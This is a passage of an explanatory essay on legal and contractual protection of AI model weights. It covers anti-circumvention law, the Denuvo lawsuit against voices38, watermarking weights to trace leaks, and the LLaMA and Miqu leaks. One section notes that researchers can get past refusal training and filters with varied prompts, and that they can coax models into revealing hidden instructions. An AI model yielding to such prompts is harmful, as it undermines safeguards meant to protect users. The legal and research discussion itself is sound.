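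The comparison with a compiler is weaker than it looks, because machine code preserves what the programmer wrote, while a developer who selects the training data writes nothing that the weights preserve. The case against copyright therefore seems somewhat stronger for the weights alone. But people do write the inference software, which is a protected work. If one layer of encryption covers both, anyone who breaks it to reach the weights also gains access to the software. A developer that encrypts the weights in a separate file may have a weaker claim.

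The EU's counterpart is Article 6 of its 2001 copyright directive, which also covers both circumvention and the tools for it. The article extends to databases that earn protection through investment instead of creativity. Model weights probably do not qualify, even if they were expensive to train, because EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that users can look up individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. A separate, narrower directive covers computer programs. It targets people who circulate circumvention tools, or hold them for commercial purposes, when the tools have no other intended use.

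In a 2014 case about Nintendo consoles, the EU's highest court held that the law protects only proportionate locks, and told national courts to consider whether another measure would have interfered less with lawful uses. A developer whose lock blocks far more than copying might therefore find the lock harder to enforce in the EU.

### The exemption that AI researchers didn't get

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumvention. In October 2024, the Librarian refused an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The original petition concerned bias in generative models, but its supporters also wanted to cover other harmful outputs, such as sexual images and copies of protected works.

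The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, considered this research valuable and probably lawful. She recommended refusing the exemption because she didn't think section 1201 was preventing the research. The researchers had complained about cloud services' accounts, query limits, and safeguards such as filters and refusal training. Most district courts don't treat using a valid password without permission as circumvention, so opening a new account after a ban probably isn't circumvention either. A query limit only makes the user wait. Filters and refusal training don't control access to a work, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets past them without any key.

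The Register also thought that an unnecessary exemption might do harm by implying that similar research not covered by one was illegal. The NTIA, a government agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the researchers and argued that tricking a model into revealing its hidden instructions could count as circumvention.

By the Register's reasoning, the companies' power over researchers comes mainly from their terms of service and their control of accounts. In one case in the record, an artist had reported that the image generator Midjourney copied protected material. Midjourney banned him, banned the two accounts he then opened to finish the work, and kept his subscription fees.

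By the Register's reasoning, an output filter on a user's own machine probably isn't an access control either, so deleting it may not violate section 1201, although it could breach the licence or infringe the copyright in the program. She limited her analysis to cloud services because she had almost no evidence about devices that people own. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* concludes that section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking DRM or encryption for good-faith AI research that isn't about security. Someone who decrypts a hospital's local model to look for racial bias may therefore have less legal protection than someone who decrypts it to look for security flaws.

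The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets out the timetable for the next round of exemptions. On 28 October 2026 the Office announced that the Register intended to renew all but one of the existing exemptions, and sorted the contested renewal and the new requests into ten classes. Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. AI researchers will need better evidence than last time, such as a specific project that someone abandoned for fear of section 1201.

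### Irdeto against voices38

Irdeto sued the game cracker voices38 under section 1201 on 14 September 2026 in a federal court in northern California. The case does not raise the question of whether copyright covers model weights, because Denuvo protects games. VGC reported that the complaint lists 26 games and that Irdeto seeks damages and an order against circumventing Denuvo in any "past, present, or future video game".

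Irdeto doesn't know who voices38 is. The complaint identifies him by a Discord user number, a Reddit account and seven accounts on the games shop Steam. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, reported that Irdeto was subpoenaing Discord and Reddit for information, but doubted that voices38 had given either of them his real details. Voices38 wrote on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal", and soon afterwards released a crack of *Phantom Blade Zero*.

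The lawsuit seems to have had more effect on people it didn't name. On 27 September, 13 days after Irdeto filed it, reports spread that DenuvOwO, the group behind many of the hypervisor bypasses, had disbanded. A member had cited legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). The reports rely on forum and social media posts, and the group could return under another name. Still, the timing and the stated reason suggest that the threat of a lawsuit can stop some skilled attackers.

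DenuvOwO had already released bypasses for more than 60 games, and these stayed in circulation. One forum user thought that each release included the bypass's source code, which would make it easy for someone else to continue the work.

An earlier case went further because the authorities knew whom to arrest. In 2018 Bulgarian police seized the computers of a cracker called Voksi after Irdeto complained, and his group's website closed (*PCGamesN's Denuvo takes legal action against cracker Voksi*). He was 21, according to Irdeto's statement in eTeknix's *Denuvo Sues Revolt's Founder 'Voksi' For Game Piracy*, and said he would stop. Other people went on cracking Denuvo games. Notebookcheck reported that one of them, 0xZeOn, had returned with a crack of *Far Cry 5* about a week before Irdeto sued voices38.

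Deterrence protects games better than it protects AI models. Each new game has to be cracked, so deterring a cracker protects future releases. A model's weights have to be posted only once, so a court order against posting them again does little for the developer. A commercial rival has more to lose, because it would need to keep using the stolen model in its products. The developer might recognise the model there, and a court could order the rival to stop using it.

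### Contracts with customers the developer knows

A contract can forbid copying, extraction and distillation even if no one owns copyright in the weights. It binds only the people who agree to it, so it works best when the developer has few customers and knows them all.

The developer can insist on the right to audit. Its inspectors could count the machines that run the model, check the seals on the racks and ask who has had access. This is practical if the model runs in 20 hospitals, but not if it runs on a million laptops.

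The contract can also set the sum a customer owes if the model leaks. US courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is meant as a punishment. The customer must also be able to pay, and a regional hospital couldn't reimburse a developer for a model that cost as much to train as GPT-4. Losing its licence, its reputation and the jobs of those responsible may be a more realistic threat.

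To enforce any of this, the developer has to know whose copy leaked. One method is to mark each customer's weights with a fingerprint. For example, the developer could shift 64 groups of weights up or down in a different random pattern for each customer, by amounts too small to affect the answers noticeably. When a file leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights to reveal the customer's pattern.

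Fine-tuning may damage the fingerprint, but some damage is tolerable. If it reverses 12 of the 64 shifts, the file still matches the leaker's pattern in 52 places. Another customer's pattern would match in about 32 places by chance, with a standard deviation of

√64 / 2 = 4

so 52 matches is five standard deviations above what chance would produce. With 20 customers, the probability that any of the other 19 would match that well is less than one in 100,000.

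Two customers could also average their copies. The shifts cancel out where their patterns differ, but the patterns agree in about 32 of the 64 places, and the marks that survive there identify both customers. The method fails if enough customers cooperate. It also fails if a thief trains a new model on the original model's answers, because the new model's weights never contained the marks. Even when the marks survive, they can't show who leaked the copy. A customer may say that a burglar or a hacker took the file, so the contract should make the customer responsible for its copy however the leak happens.

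Trade secret law gives the developer another claim that doesn't depend on copyright. It protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, which can include weights. US law allows people to reverse engineer a product they lawfully obtained, so the developer needs a contract that forbids it. Trade secret protection also largely ends once the weights are public, and someone who downloads them from a website hasn't signed that contract.

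### Two leaks without a broken lock

Meta announced its LLaMA language models on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and decided on applications case by case. Approved applicants received ordinary, readable files. On 3 March someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network without a central server. A week later a programmer released free software that ran the smallest model on a laptop.

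Meta said it would keep giving approved researchers access. It also sent takedown notices, and GitHub removed a page with a program for downloading the weights. The notices relied on a claim of copyright that no court had confirmed, and they couldn't remove the copies that people already had or shared through BitTorrent. Section 1201 was little help, because the leaker apparently didn't need to break any encryption. In July Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial uses. It said that more than 100,000 people had requested access to the original, which is far too many for a company to know and audit.

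Mistral, a French developer, had given one of its models to a small number of early customers. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user posted a compressed version on Hugging Face under the name "Miqu". Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of those customers. He said the copy was watermarked, but didn't say whether Mistral had used the watermark to identify the customer. Mistral may have been able to do so without it, because so few customers had the model.

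Having few customers helped Mistral trace the leak to one of them within three days, while Meta never publicly named a leaker. But Mistral was no better able than Meta to get its model back. Mensch didn't demand that Hugging Face remove it and instead suggested, apparently as a joke, that the uploader might consider giving credit. Users soon converted the files into a form better suited to further training. Mistral could have ended the customer's access or claimed damages, but it hasn't said whether it did either. It could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and it was about to release a better one. A developer worried about misuse would have had the same few options and much more reason to regret the leak.

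### What lawful users lose

Locks also stop lawful users from using what they bought. The exemptions to section 1201 give some idea of this burden. Hospitals and independent technicians, for example, needed an exemption to bypass the locks on medical devices they were repairing. According to DOTmed, the Librarian granted it in 2021 and renewed it in 2024, and it expires in October 2027. Because opponents objected, it is the only exemption the Register doesn't plan to renew automatically this time, so its supporters have to make their case again.

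An exemption covers breaking the lock, but the statute expressly prevents people from using the exemption as a defence against the ban on supplying tools. A hospital may therefore be allowed to unlock its scanner, even though a company is not allowed to sell it a program for doing so. Larger hospitals may have staff who can write their own program, but a small clinic probably doesn't.

Researchers who analyse large collections of books and films by computer have a similar problem. Two of them told the U.S. Copyright Office that a scholar elsewhere who had bought the same books would have to spend thousands of dollars decrypting and checking them again. The Register thought most of the expense came from preparing the material rather than from the digital locks. But she agreed that the old exemption was too narrow, and recommended letting outside researchers at non-profit universities work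 with collections that others had already prepared.

Restrictions can also hinder preservation, though this problem takes longer to appear. The current exemptions include one for libraries, archives and museums that preserve software, according to a renewal form from the American Council of the Blind. Legal permission may not be enough if an AI model gets its key from the developer's server, because an archive may be left with an encrypted file that nobody can run once the server closes. Scientists who used the model would then be unable to repeat their experiments, and a patient who wanted to challenge an old diagnosis made with it couldn't have it checked.

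Restrictions can also reduce privacy. A developer that enforces its rules by collecting logs may see questions its customer wanted to keep in-house. Even a licence check can reveal when and where someone uses the model.

The broadest objection is that restrictions give developers too much power. Developers decide which questions a model may answer, and can end a customer's access or withdraw a product that the customer's work depends on. Their judgement can be poor in cases they didn't foresee. While investigating an attack on its systems in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models because closed models blocked its analysis. An investigator has to show the model the attacker's code and commands, and a filter can't easily distinguish a victim's request from an attacker's. A local model with a filter that the customer couldn't remove might also have blocked the analysis, and Hugging Face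 couldn't wait for the developer to make an exception.

Developers reply that some people ask for dangerous help because they intend to use it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) begins with a recent revelation that Claude had been used in ways that could support biological weapons. Claude is a closed model, so restrictions don't prevent every misuse, but Anthropic can still suspend an account or change its safeguards. Most victims of a biological attack would never have used the model, and the inconvenience to its users has to be weighed against the harm to those victims.

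The other argument for restrictions is that they protect investment. The Copyright Alliance's *Anti-Circumvention of Technological Protection Measures* argues that access controls encourage copyright owners to offer their work online and in new formats. Similarly, a company that has spent $100 million on an AI model may offer it only as a cloud service if it can't protect local copies. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside server would then be unable to use the model, which is worse for the hospital than using a restricted copy.

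Both arguments weaken once people can download an equally capable open-weight model, but the lock still burdens archivists, researchers and repairers. An AI developer could eventually remove the lock, as many game publishers do with Denuvo. The developer's contract could promise customers a permanent key on a fixed date or when the developer closes its key server. If the weights may reveal patients' records, the developer would have to keep the lock and let an archive run the model under supervision.
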